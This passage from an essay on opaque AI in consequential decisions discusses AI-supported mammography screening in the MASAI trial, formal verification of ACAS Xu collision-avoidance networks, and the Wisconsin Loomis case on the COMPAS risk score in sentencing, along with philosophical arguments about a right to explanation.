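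The meaning of a score may differ between clinics. About 7 percent of women in the interim AI group scored 10, whereas *Performance of artificial intelligence in 7533 consecutive prevalent screening mammograms* reports 10.6 percent for women attending an Australian programme for the first time. This doesn't mean the software was wrong in either country, since women at a first screening differ from those who have attended for years. An Australian clinic that copied the Swedish rule would still send a larger share of women to two radiologists and save less work.

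The software changes too. Lång and colleagues plan to store the trial's mammograms so that researchers can run new versions on them and compare the scores with what is now known about each woman. This check is useful and takes little effort, but it cannot show how radiologists would respond to the new scores, and the stored images will resemble current ones less each year. Clinics also need to monitor the system in use, but interval cancers take up to two years to appear, and by then a vendor may have replaced the version that missed them. Changes in recall rates or in the share of women with each score can reveal problems sooner, though less precisely. During the trial, the researchers watched whether recalls fell below the clinic's earlier average of 2.1 percent, which could have meant that radiologists were missing cancers.

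Good average results can also hide failures in a small group. Suppose one woman in twenty belonged to a minority in which AI support doubled the number of interval cancers. The AI group would have included about 2,650 of these women, and they would have had nine or ten interval cancers instead of about five. Nobody would notice five additional cases among 82. Gommers and colleagues found that the gain in sensitivity held across ages and levels of breast density, which is reassuring because dense tissue makes tumours harder to see. They did not have the data to check whether it also held across race or ethnicity.

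Those who defend using AI because it is reliable can fairly answer that the trial also lacks this information about double reading without AI, and that researchers should record it and test again. But these points also mean that a clinic serving a very different population has less evidence than the headline figures suggest. It should collect its own before it stops using a second reader.

### How radiologists respond to the software

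A radiologist who sees a score may rely on it instead of her own reading of the mammogram. Dratsch and colleagues measured this automation bias in 2023 by asking 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced readers rated about 80 percent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20 percent when it was wrong. The most experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82 to 46 percent.

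Lång and colleagues expected the scores to influence radiologists and tried to use this. Radiologists should raise fewer false alarms at low scores if they know that cancer is very rare there, and look harder at a score of 10 if they know that it is common. The researchers take the unchanged rate of false alarms as a sign that the influence did no harm, but false alarms are only one kind of mistake. A radiologist who trusts a low score too much will miss a cancer, which would appear later as an interval cancer. The interval cancer results, which were also no worse, are therefore better evidence that the influence did no harm.

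The radiologists also seem to have kept their own judgement. The software flagged the 490 examinations with the highest risk, about 1 percent of the total, and the radiologists were instructed to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They recalled 189 of them, of whom 136 had cancer. However, fifteen of the sixteen radiologists had worked in breast imaging for more than two years, and only those fifteen could read examinations alone. Dratsch's results suggest that a clinic with junior staff should not expect the same independence from the software.

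Another arrangement prevents the network's result from influencing the radiologists' first readings. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study in which two radiologists read each examination without seeing the network's result. A high score from the network sent the case to a meeting even if neither radiologist had found it suspicious. This arrangement does not reduce the number of first readings.

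Radiologists might also lose skill over the years. The best-known evidence of such a loss comes from colonoscopy. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, lists colonoscopy and breast screening as the areas with the strongest evidence of benefit from AI. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported on 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced software for spotting growths in the bowel. The study covered only examinations done without the software. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28 percent of these before the software was introduced and in 22 percent afterwards. That is a large drop for a few months, though the study compared two periods instead of assigning doctors at random, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of it.

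The same radiologists read images for both groups in MASAI, so if working with the software had weakened their unaided reading, they would have found fewer cancers in the control group and the AI group would have looked better by comparison. That doesn't seem to have happened, since they found about 5 cancers per 1,000 women in the control group, the same rate as in the programme before the trial. But they rolled a die before each session to decide which group's images to read, so they went on practising without the software about half the time, which radiologists in an ordinary clinic would not do. A clinic that wants to preserve the skill could schedule sessions without the software and compare the results over time.

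In *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) use these human reactions to argue for interpretable models. Patients benefit from a system only through what doctors do with its output. Doctors may misread the output of a system they don't understand, or ignore its good advice, especially after seeing it make a mistake. A less accurate system that doctors understand could therefore lead to better health than a more accurate one that they don't. Hatherley and colleagues say that a blanket preference for accuracy may itself be a lethal prejudice, though they do not want to ban opaque systems.

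They are right that accuracy on stored images does not guarantee better care. But MASAI measured what happened when radiologists used the scores, including any they ignored or misunderstood, so the gap between accuracy and care is much smaller here. Their argument is a good reason for hospitals to run trials of the whole arrangement of radiologists and software, but it is not evidence that an interpretable system would do better in one. MASAI did not test an interpretable system, so it cannot show that one would do worse. Whether explanations improve doctors' decisions has to be tested separately.

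### Whether care requires a doctor who can give reasons

Some philosophers object to opaque systems in medicine even when they work. They argue that doctors owe patients respect as well as effective treatment. A patient who receives bad news or has to choose between treatments is entitled to ask why, they say, and a doctor who can only answer that the computer recommended it has failed that patient. They consider lithium different because a doctor can say which symptoms led her to prescribe it and which trials support it, even if she can't explain what it does in the brain.

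Durán and Jongsma reply that doctors need to explain the options and what each would mean for the patient, and can do this without explaining the algorithm. They also point out that doctors take responsibility for using MRI scanners whose workings few of them fully understand. The comparison is imperfect because a scanner produces a picture for the doctor to interpret, while a risk score is already an interpretation.

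The objection has little force against the way MASAI handled recalls, because a radiologist had looked at the images and decided that something needed checking. The radiologist could point to the spot and explain what was worrying about it. Even critics of opaque systems often accept them as a second opinion if the doctor can confirm the finding herself.

The objection has more force against the decision to use one reader. Nobody confirmed that a woman with a score of 4 could safely do without a second radiologist. The decision was based on her score alone, and no one could have told her why she got a 4. She can be given evidence about women with similar scores. That may be enough for this decision, because the usual method would not give her reasons either. If two radiologists cleared her, she would learn only that they saw nothing suspicious.

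A woman in the trial could also influence the outcome without understanding the network. Invitation letters described the trial, and women could decline at their appointment, though only 127 of the first 80,160 did. The Swedish Ethical Review Authority waived written consent. A woman who reported a lump could be recalled whatever her score, and such symptoms led to 114 of the 440 recalls among women with scores of 1 to 9. A clinic that adopts the method should continue to allow recalls for symptoms and tell women that a low score is no reason to ignore one.

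### What the trial licenses

The trial supports using Transpara 1.7.0 to decide whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram, provided that the equipment and population are similar to the trial's and that experienced radiologists see the scores and make the final decision. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that many Swedish regions have begun to introduce AI-supported screening. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, says there that getting started takes little more than connecting the software to existing computer systems. She also told ecancer that hospitals should introduce it cautiously and monitor it continuously, which is harder and more expensive than installing it.

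Other uses need their own evidence. Hospitals could let the network replace one of the two readers for every woman, recall women automatically above a certain score, or clear low scores without a radiologist. The trial cannot show what would happen under the last option, because a radiologist read every low-scoring examination. That option will be tempting because women with scores of 1 to 7 accounted for about two thirds of the readings that remained in the AI group, and radiologists found only six cancers among 30,464 of them. A health service might reasonably decide that those six do not justify the work. Jessie Gommers, the first author of the final results, says that they do not support replacing radiologists, since the method still requires at least one to read each mammogram.

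## An aircraft collision-avoidance network checked by proof

A collision-avoidance system tracks nearby aircraft and recommends a manoeuvre when one of them comes too close. Midair collisions are too rare to count in a trial, unlike the missed cancers in the Swedish trial, so engineers test these systems in simulated encounters. Simulation covers only the encounters they run. In 2017, researchers at Stanford University used mathematical proof to check a set of small neural networks on every input within stated ranges. The networks were prototypes for ACAS Xu, the unmanned-aircraft version of the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) family.

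### How ACAS X gets its advice

The developers of ACAS X modeled how encounters unfold and had a computer work out the best advice from the model, rather than writing out the advice for each situation themselves or training a program on past flights. The model, called a Markov decision process, lists the possible situations and actions, the probability that each action will lead from one situation to another, and how bad each outcome is.

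For horizontal manoeuvres in ACAS Xu, seven values describe a situation: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its direction, its heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they are no longer safely separated in height, and the previous advice. The five possible actions are "clear of conflict", which means that no turn is needed, and a weak turn (1.5 degrees per second) or strong turn (3 degrees per second) to the left or right.

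The developers give a collision a very high cost and an alert a low one. An optimiser then computes a score for every action *a* in every situation *s*:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *c*(*s*, *a*) + Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) min<sub>a′</sub> *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

Here *c* is the immediate cost, *P* is the probability that situation *s*′ comes next, and the last term is the future cost if the system keeps choosing the best action. The action with the lowest score is best. Dynamic programming solves this equation by breaking the problem into single steps and using the answers for later situations to compute those for earlier ones.

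People can read and dispute everything that goes into the calculation. If the system treats a collision as 10,000 times worse than an alert (an invented ratio), it will alert whenever doing so cuts the chance of a collision by more than one in 10,000. A pilot who finds that too cautious can argue for a lower ratio. The quality of the advice also depends on the model's accuracy. If real drones turn more sharply than the model assumes, the advice it ranks best may be poor in practice.

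### From a table to a network

The optimiser produces a table of scores. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) reports that the full table for ACAS Xu took up hundreds of gigabytes. The developers thinned it out in regions where the scores changed smoothly, which left 120 million situations with five scores each. The smaller table still took up over 2 gigabytes, too much for certified aircraft computers. Certifying new hardware is slow and expensive, so the developers looked for a version smaller than about 120 megabytes.

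Decision trees of up to 100 megabytes chose a different action from the table in more than 6 percent of situations. A neural network did better with only 2.4 megabytes. The researchers trained it to reproduce the table's scores, with an added penalty for errors that could change which action scored best. The penalty raised the share of cases in which the network kept the table's turning advice from 72 to 74 percent to 90 to 94 percent. In millions of simulated encounters, the final version beat the table on most measures of safety and efficiency and did slightly worse on one. Julian and colleagues think smoothing out abrupt jumps between neighbouring table entries helped the network.

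Nobody could read all 600 million scores in the table, but an engineer could look up any of them, and a simple program could check them all. That check would cover every score the system could use, because the system used the nearest entry for situations that fell between entries. The network instead calculates scores for any combination of distances, angles and speeds, so comparing it with the table at 120 million points does not establish what it does between them. The developers had a complete written standard of good advice before they trained the network, so the opacity came from compressing the table into a network.

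They later replaced the single network with 45 smaller ones to speed up the calculation. Each smaller network covers one combination of previous advice and time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and takes the other five values as inputs. Each has about 13,000 parameters and 300 hidden units (those between input and output).

### How a solver proves a property

Formal verification means proving that a system meets an exactly stated requirement. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, wrote ten requirements, which they called properties, for the ACAS Xu networks. The third says that if an intruder is close, straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft, the network must not advise "clear of conflict". In symbols, for every input with

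1500 ≤ *ρ* ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ *θ* ≤ 0.06, *ψ* ≥ 3.10, *v*<sub>own</sub> ≥ 980, *v*<sub>int</sub> ≥ 960

the scores must satisfy

*Q*<sub>clear</sub> > min(*Q*<sub>weak left</sub>, *Q*<sub>weak right</sub>, *Q*<sub>strong left</sub>, *Q*<sub>strong right</sub>).

The distance *ρ* is in feet. The intruder's direction *θ* and relative heading *ψ* are in radians, and the two speeds are in feet per second. An angle of 0.06 radians is about 3.4 degrees.

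A program called a solver looks for an input within these ranges that breaks the rule. If it finds one, it returns that input as a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network on it. If the solver shows that no such input exists, it has proved that the rule holds for every one of the infinitely many inputs in the ranges.

The search is possible because each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the result if it is positive, or zero otherwise. Once the solver has fixed which units output zero, the rest of the network is linear arithmetic, and a standard method called the simplex algorithm can settle the question. But 300 units with two states each have 2<sup>300</sup> combinations, a 91-digit number, so the solver cannot try them all.

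A toy network shows how it avoids this. The network has one input, *x*, which lies between −1 and 1, and two hidden units. One unit gives *x* when *x* is positive and the other gives −*x* when *x* is negative, with zero otherwise, and the network adds the two. An engineer wants to prove that the output never exceeds 1. Each unit gives at most 1, so a rough first bound on the output is 2, which is not good enough. The solver therefore splits the problem:

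- If *x* is zero or more, the second unit gives zero and the output is *x*, which is at most 1.
- If *x* is negative, the first unit gives zero and the output is −*x*, which is also at most 1.

These cases cover every input, so the property holds. If the engineer had asked for an output that never exceeds 0.5, the first case would have produced a counterexample, such as *x* = 0.7.

Reluplex, the solver that Katz and colleagues built, starts with trial values that may break the rules for some units. It repairs these violations one at a time and splits on a unit only after repeated repairs fail. It also keeps tightening the bounds on each unit's value. After it had split on about a tenth of the units, these bounds often fixed the state of all the others. Some problems will still be too hard for it, because verification is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every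 case.

### What Reluplex found

| Property | Networks checked | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. For a distant, much slower intruder, the "clear" score stays below a set limit | 45 | Proved for 41, timed out on 4 | 4.6 days |
| 2. In the same situation, "clear" is never the worst option | 36 | Proved for 1, counterexamples for 35 | 23 hours |
| 3. Never "clear" with an intruder close ahead and approaching | 42 | Proved for all | 7.8 hours |
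| 4. Never "clear" with a slower intruder close ahead and flying the same way | 42 | Proved for all | 3.5 hours |
| 5, 6, 9 and 10. Specific advice in four other regions | 1 each | Proved | 3.7 days |
| 7. No strong turn if vertical separation is large | 1 | Timed out | – |
| 8. Only "clear" or "weak left" in a region where the last advice was "weak left" | 1 | Counterexample | 11 hours |

The counterexample to property 8 revealed a real fault. The network disagreed with the table there, as simulations had already suggested, and the researchers planned to retrain it.

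The researchers reached the opposite conclusion about the 35 counterexamples to property 2, deciding that the behaviour was acceptable. The networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice, so an aircraft that has been told to turn may get the same advice for a while even when the intruder is far away. The solver had correctly found that the networks broke the rule, but people had to decide whether the networks needed to obey it.

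A successful proof can also guarantee less than its wording suggests. In property 3, the aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more from at most 1,800 feet away. If they are at the same height, they will meet in less than a second, and a strong turn would move an aircraft sideways by only about 20 feet in that time. A network that failed property 3 would be alarming, but one that passes could still give its first warning too late. To prove that aircraft following the advice will not collide, engineers would also have to model how the aircraft move after each turn. Katz and colleagues suggested combining their method with earlier work that did this for a controller stored as a table.

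### What solvers can verify now

The times in the table are out of date. Solver developers now compare their programs at an annual competition, which had eight teams in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). In the July 2026 round, three solvers settled all 186 ACAS Xu queries, proving 139 and refuting 47, with a limit of 116 seconds for each query (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The competition applies the first four properties to all 45 networks, including some that the 2017 study left out, so a refutation does not always mean a fault.

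The largest network in the competition was an image classifier with 138 million parameters, more than 10,000 times as many as one ACAS Xu network. The winning solver, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 queries about whether limited changes to between one and all 150,528 of an image's input values could alter the classification. This does not show that the solver can verify large networks in general. When the inputs can vary only slightly, most hidden units probably stay in the same state, which leaves the solver few cases to check separately.

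Other networks are much harder to verify. The competition's vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models, had only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, and their designers deliberately made them shallow and narrow. Large language models have billions of parameters. Solvers can fail even on networks trained to be easy to verify. One image classifier classified about 85 percent of its test images correctly, but α,β-CROWN could prove for only 60 percent that small changes would not alter a correct answer, and it ran out of time on another 14 percent. A version of that network built to withstand changes four times as large was right only 58 percent of the time.

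### Checking the solver's answer

A counterexample is easy to check, but a claim that none exists depends on the solver being correct. Several solvers in the 2026 competition gave wrong answers or failed to supply a valid counterexample. An unfinished newcomer did so 955 times, an established solver 94 times, and even α,β-CROWN once, in a test designed to contain hidden counterexamples. Most solvers also model the network in exact arithmetic, while a computer running it rounds at every step, so an input close to the boundary may violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another. Reluplex rounded its own calculations for speed, and Katz and colleagues acknowledged that its safeguards did not guarantee a correct verdict.

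Vibecheck, the solver that came second, was largely written by another opaque system, Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code. Doug Webbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University used the agent to create the solver in two months. Vibecheck incurred no penalties for wrong answers, which is good evidence that its code is correct but not proof. The organisers want solvers eventually to produce a proof whenever they claim that a property holds. A separate, simpler program could then check the proof, so nobody would have to trust the solver.

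Mathematicians already have such programs. In Lean, a widely used one, a person or a machine writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small core program checks that every step follows from the rules of logic. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many came with Lean proofs. A mathematician can accept these without knowing how the model found them, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on what produced it. OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors, so people have to check those arguments line by line.

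Someone must also check that the formal theorem matches the claim in the manuscript. A slip in a definition can turn a famous conjecture into a trivial statement whose proof Lean will correctly accept. The mathematical proofs are easier to rely on than a collision-avoidance network's advice in one respect, because a theorem needs checking only once and Lean will reject the model's next proof if it is wrong. There is no time in flight to check each piece of advice, so engineers have to prove in advance that the network will behave properly across a range of situations.

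### Requirements that nobody can write down

Proof can replace understanding the network's reasoning only for requirements that people can state exactly. Collision avoidance suits proof unusually well because the inputs are distances, angles and speeds, and "never advise clear" is an inequality between the network's scores. Nobody can write an inequality over pixel brightness that holds exactly when a mammogram shows cancer. A solver might prove that small pixel changes would not alter a network's classification of one mammogram, but the classification could still be wrong.

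The same difficulty arises with text. One set of queries in the competition concerns small networks that sort sentences, for example to recognise when someone is asking a chatbot whether it is human. The requirement is that rewording a question should not change the result. No formula defines "the same meaning", so the designers turned each sentence and several rewordings into lists of 30 numbers and drew the smallest box that contained them all. The best solvers proved the requirement for 418 boxes and refuted it for 662. Some points in a box may match no real sentence, and a rewording nobody thought of may fall outside it, so a proof about the box is only indirect evidence of how the network will handle what people type.

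Even an exact requirement helps only if someone thinks of it. Today's solvers could probably check the small Pittsburgh pneumonia network for the asthma pattern across every possible patient at once, but people would still have to work out which other patterns to look for. The ACAS Xu developers were better placed because they could compare the network with the table.

### What aviation regulators ask for

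Passengers and people on the ground cannot inspect a collision-avoidance system or appeal against its advice in time. They depend on regulators to check it, so auditability matters more than contestability. Under conventional aviation software standards, developers trace each piece of code back to a written requirement. They cannot do this for a trained network, because no particular parameter implements a requirement such as "do not advise clear when an intruder is close ahead".

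The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developed learning assurance, an approach that extends the checks to the data and the training process. In a 2026 paper for aviation authorities, EASA asks for evidence that a system does its job safely and reliably within a declared operational domain, the range of conditions it is meant for. Developers have to control how they collect, select and label data, test the system's robustness, and monitor it in use. Declaring the domain partly addresses distribution shift. It also suits formal verification, since a proof covers only the input ranges the engineers specified.

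EASA also asks for explainability, which the paper describes as the information that users, organisations and authorities need to understand, for example, what the system is for and where its limits lie. This does not necessarily include an account of what each hidden unit does. An ACAS Xu developer could supply much of that information with the encounter model, the table and a list of proved and refuted properties. A remote pilot would need less, perhaps only the intruder's position and the recommended turn.

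These requirements do not yet bind every part of aviation. EASA published its first detailed proposal on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's notice *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). Unmanned Airspace, a trade publication, reports that the consultation was to last three months and that the proposal covers AI that assists people and AI that works in a team with them. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* adds that the requirements depend on how much authority a system has and how far it affects safety. A network that advises a remote pilot would therefore fit the proposal more easily than one that turns the aircraft by itself. Bailey (2025) reports in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to build the general framework into the rules for particular areas of aviation.

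Industry has been writing a joint standard for developing and certifying equipment that contains machine learning, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. The standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International set up a joint committee in 2019. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft from August to mid-September 2025, and the committee's presentation that August, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave a target publication date of June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's page, lists a separate analysis of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning, in which systems learn by trial and error, with a target date of June 2027.

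## A secret risk score in a criminal sentence

A defendant is supposed to be able to challenge the evidence that a court uses to sentence him. In Wisconsin, a judge sent Eric Loomis to prison after reading a report that rated him a high risk for further crime. The company that sold the rating system would not disclose how the system weighed the facts about him. Loomis challenged the sentence. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld it in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) but restricted how judges may use such ratings.

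### The score and the sentence

Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The plea agreement allowed the judge to consider the dropped charges, and the judge found the prosecution's account of the shooting more believable than Loomis's.

After accepting the plea, the judge ordered a presentence report on Loomis's background. The report came with scores from COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial tool made by Northpointe. COMPAS takes facts about a person from the criminal file and an interview, compares them with data on a larger group, and rates the risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, the core version has 137 questions, including whether a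 parent ever went to jail and how many friends take illegal drugs, and it labels scores of 8 to 10 as high. Loomis rated high on all three of its scales, which cover reoffending before trial, reoffending in general and violent reoffending.

The presentence report warned against using the scores to decide whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. The prosecutor asked the judge to take them into account anyway. The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community, and ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history under supervision, and the risk assessment. Loomis received six years in prison followed by five under supervision.

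### What Loomis could check

Due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair legal procedure, entitles a defendant to a sentence based on accurate information. Loomis argued that he could not test the accuracy of his score because Northpointe treated its method as a trade secret. He also argued that the score described a group rather than him individually, and that it improperly took his sex into account.

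In earlier cases, appeal courts had overturned sentences because the defendant never saw information that the judge had used. The Wisconsin Supreme Court thought Loomis was better off because he and the judge had the same copy of the COMPAS report. It listed 21 questions and answers about his criminal history, including that he had 12 previous arrests, and he could have corrected any wrong answer. But this let him check only the inputs. If COMPAS gave far too much weight to arrests that never led to a conviction, the score would be wrong even if every answer was right. The court said he could have used other information to show that the score was inaccurate, but he would have had to do this without seeing how COMPAS calculated it.

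The judge knew no more than Loomis did. David Thompson, an expert witness for the defence, testified that the court didn't know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people in Wisconsin, New York or California. Wisconsin had not tested the tool on its own offenders, and studies elsewhere had mixed results. Researchers who reviewed the evidence for California's prison system in 2007 could not recommend using COMPAS on individuals. A 2010 study for the same system found that the general scale met the conventional standard of accuracy but the violence scale did not. New York's 2012 study found the tool's accuracy satisfactory.

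On the second claim, Northpointe's own guide states, as Loomis argued, that the scores predict how groups behave. Wisconsin's corrections department gave the example of a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a record of failing under supervision, who will score medium or high for violence even without ever having committed a violent offence. The department expected its staff to disagree with the score in about a tenth of cases. The court decided that group data could still help a judge who weighed it with other facts. This is reasonable, because a judge who predicts from experience is also comparing the defendant with other people.

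The secrecy mattered most in the argument about sex. Loomis believed that COMPAS counted being male as a risk factor. The state said that COMPAS assessed men and women in the same way and then compared each person with others of the same sex. Nobody in court could determine which account was right. The justices approved the method anyway because they held that using sex made the scores more accurate.

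### The conditions the court set

All seven justices voted to uphold the sentence. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016) notes that the developer of COMPAS had said he did not design it for sentencing. The court agreed that COMPAS was poorly suited to deciding the length of a sentence, since punishment and deterrence are also aims of sentencing and COMPAS does not measure what anyone deserves.

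Judges therefore may not use a score to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. They may use it to help decide whether an offender can live safely in the community under supervision, but it must not be the determining factor. They must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Every presentence report with a COMPAS score has to include these limits and five warnings:

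- Northpointe has used trade secrecy to withhold how it weighs the factors and calculates the scores.
- The scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS rates a disproportionate share of minority offenders as high risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has validated it for Wisconsin.
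- Northpointe developed it to help corrections departments decide on treatment, supervision and parole.

These warnings give a judge reason to doubt a score but no way to correct it. A judge who reads that COMPAS may overestimate minority offenders' risk cannot work out the right score for the person in front of her. *Algorithmic Injustice*, a law journal article, argues that the ruling failed to protect defendants' right to due process.

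Two justices also wrote separate opinions. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack clarified that a judge may consider COMPAS along with other facts but may not rely on it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson would have required judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. She recalled that the justices had repeatedly asked the lawyers how COMPAS worked and got few answers. She criticized the court for refusing Northpointe's offer to file a brief about the tool's history and accuracy, writing that "the court needed all the help it could get".

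### A model with two variables

Simon Chesterman notes in *AI's "Black Box" Problem* that Loomis's problem was secrecy, which a court can end by ordering disclosure. The case for keeping COMPAS secret depends partly on how much better it predicts than a formula anyone could publish.

In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) found that COMPAS predicted reoffending only slightly more accurately than people recruited online. They showed each of the 400 participants 50 short descriptions of real defendants and asked whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. On average, the participants were right 62 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for COMPAS. A linear formula with two inputs did nearly as well as COMPAS, which uses 137. The two inputs were the defendant's age and number of prior convictions, according to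 Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018).

In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020), Lin, Jung and colleagues repeated the experiment and got nearly identical results under similar conditions. They also found that statistical models can outperform people, so the 2018 result is a weak argument for going back to unaided human judgement. It is a much stronger argument against secrecy, because a defendant's lawyer could quickly check a formula with two inputs. The Wisconsin justices had some evidence of this kind in 2016, when Abrahamson cited a 2014 study in which four facts (sex, age, age at first arrest and number of prior arrests) predicted new arrests as well as COMPAS did. If the same holds for offenders in Wisconsin, Rudin's rule against using an opaque model when a readable one works equally well would exclude COMPAS.

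The usual objection to publishing a formula, that people will game it, is also weak here. COMPAS scores depend largely on criminal history, and a defendant cannot undo his past arrests. He could lie in the interview about his friends' drug use, but he can probably guess which answer looks better without seeing the formula.

### How the law treats such scores now

The ruling binds only Wisconsin's courts, and the US Supreme Court declined to review it in 2017. When the Wisconsin justices surveyed other states, Kentucky required judges to consider risk assessment results at sentencing, while West Virginia let judges decide whether to consider them. A 2019 Idaho law limits secrecy, but only for tools that courts use before trial. It requires developers to open a tool's records to public inspection, lets defendants review the calculations behind their own scores, and bars anyone from invoking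 trade secrecy to block disclosure in a criminal case.

Since February 2025, the European Union has banned systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict that a person will commit a crime. The ban exempts systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on verifiable facts.

In 2026, Cofone and Strandburg proposed a test for courts that still face secrecy claims. A court would first look at the pattern of a system's errors, which a vendor can publish without revealing its method. Large differences in errors between social groups would create a presumption in favour of further disclosure, which the organisation using the system would have to rebut.

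COMPAS would probably trigger that presumption. *Algorithmic fairness* summarises an analysis by the news organisation ProPublica of scores for more than 10,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend within two years were nearly twice as likely as comparable white defendants to have been scored as higher risk. Northpointe disputed the analysis. Under the proposed test, it would have to support its objection with evidence the other side could examine.

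### A right to an explanation

Several philosophers argue that a person in Loomis's position is owed reasons, however accurate the system is. The best-known version of this argument is Kate Vredenburgh's (2022). *Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman 2026) explains that Vredenburgh derives a right to explanation from informed self-advocacy, which is people's ability to represent their own interests to the institutions that make decisions about them. People exercise this ability when they use their knowledge of the rules to plan ahead, and when they try to get a past mistake or unfair decision put right.

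The backward-looking part fits Loomis's appeal, since he wanted to challenge how COMPAS had reached its result. The forward-looking part could also have helped him, even though he could not change his past arrests, because he pleaded guilty before anyone prepared the presentence report. With a published formula, his lawyer could have estimated the score in advance and told him how it might affect the sentence before he decided whether to plead guilty.

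Other arguments reach a similar conclusion without starting from planning. Meyerson and Mackenzie hold that a just procedure lets defendants speak and present evidence even if the court would reach the right result without hearing from them. Seth Lazar argues that people with power over others need to exercise it legitimately, and that good results don't make up for a lack of explanation. Chesterman adds that courts are supposed to assess each case individually, so a forecast drawn from many other cases is the wrong kind of basis for a legal decision.

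*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) reviews several objections to the right. Taylor, like Karlan and Kugelberg, objects that it would demand far more transparency than companies, public agencies or even scientists provide now. They would revise it heavily or reject it. Grote and Paulo doubt that ordinary people can use explanations of algorithms, because interpreting them takes statistical training and knowledge of the subject. Others accept that a right may exist but deny that self-advocacy is enough to establish it.

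The first two objections are weak in a criminal court. Wisconsin law already required judges to explain their sentences, and an appeal court could overturn a sentence if the judge had not explained the reasoning behind it. Asking for the reasoning behind a score that influenced the sentence extends that duty by one step. Loomis also had a lawyer and an expert witness who could have helped him interpret the formula. Both objections are stronger when the decision is minor or the person affected has no one to help.

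The objection about foundations is harder to answer. An explanation would help Loomis with self-advocacy, but the state does not owe him everything that would be useful to him. His interest in an explanation seems to become a right because the state was about to imprison him. This reasoning is closer to Lazar's argument about power, and it suggests that the strength of the right should depend on what an institution can do to people.

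Some philosophers propose publishing a system's purpose, error rates and known biases instead of explaining individual decisions. Buijsman thinks this helps people challenge the system as a whole but gives them no grounds to contest their own case. The Wisconsin warnings have the same weakness because they are the same for every defendant.

### Whether judges are any more transparent

John Zerilli and colleagues asked in 2019 whether people who demand explanations from algorithms apply a double standard. They argued that human decisions depend heavily on intuition that nobody can inspect. People are often mistaken about their own motives and make up reasons afterwards without realising it. They said that if we accept a judge's stated reasons despite this, we should not require a more complete account from a machine.

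*Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* (Peters, 2022) describes an experiment that supporters of this argument often cite. Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, then used sleight of hand to give them the picture they had rejected. Most people did not notice the switch and sincerely gave reasons for a choice they had not made.

The experiment raises a problem for the Wisconsin ruling. At a hearing after sentencing, the trial judge said that without COMPAS "the sentence would have been exactly the same". The Supreme Court relied on this statement to conclude that the score had made no difference. But the judge was reporting the causes of his own decision after Loomis had challenged it, and the research gives us reason to doubt such reports. He may have been right, but neither he nor the justices could verify it.

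Peters accepts that people misreport their reasons but argues that giving a reason changes what they do next. An employer who says she rejected an applicant for lack of experience has made a kind of commitment. If she then hires someone with even less experience, people will criticise her for inconsistency, which she will usually try to avoid. Some follow-up experiments support him. When participants later chose between the same two faces again, they tended to pick the one they had defended. In a study of political opinions, people who had unwittingly justified a view they did not originally hold often still held it a week later.

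A judge who cites a defendant's age as her reason can try to decide by age from then on, and others can hold her to it. A post-hoc explanation of an opaque model has no such effect on the model. Peters imagines a system that predicts reoffending from ethnicity, in records where ethnicity, age and criminal history are correlated. A separate program might explain a high score by the person's age. That explanation would be wrong and would stay wrong, because nothing makes the first system start using age.

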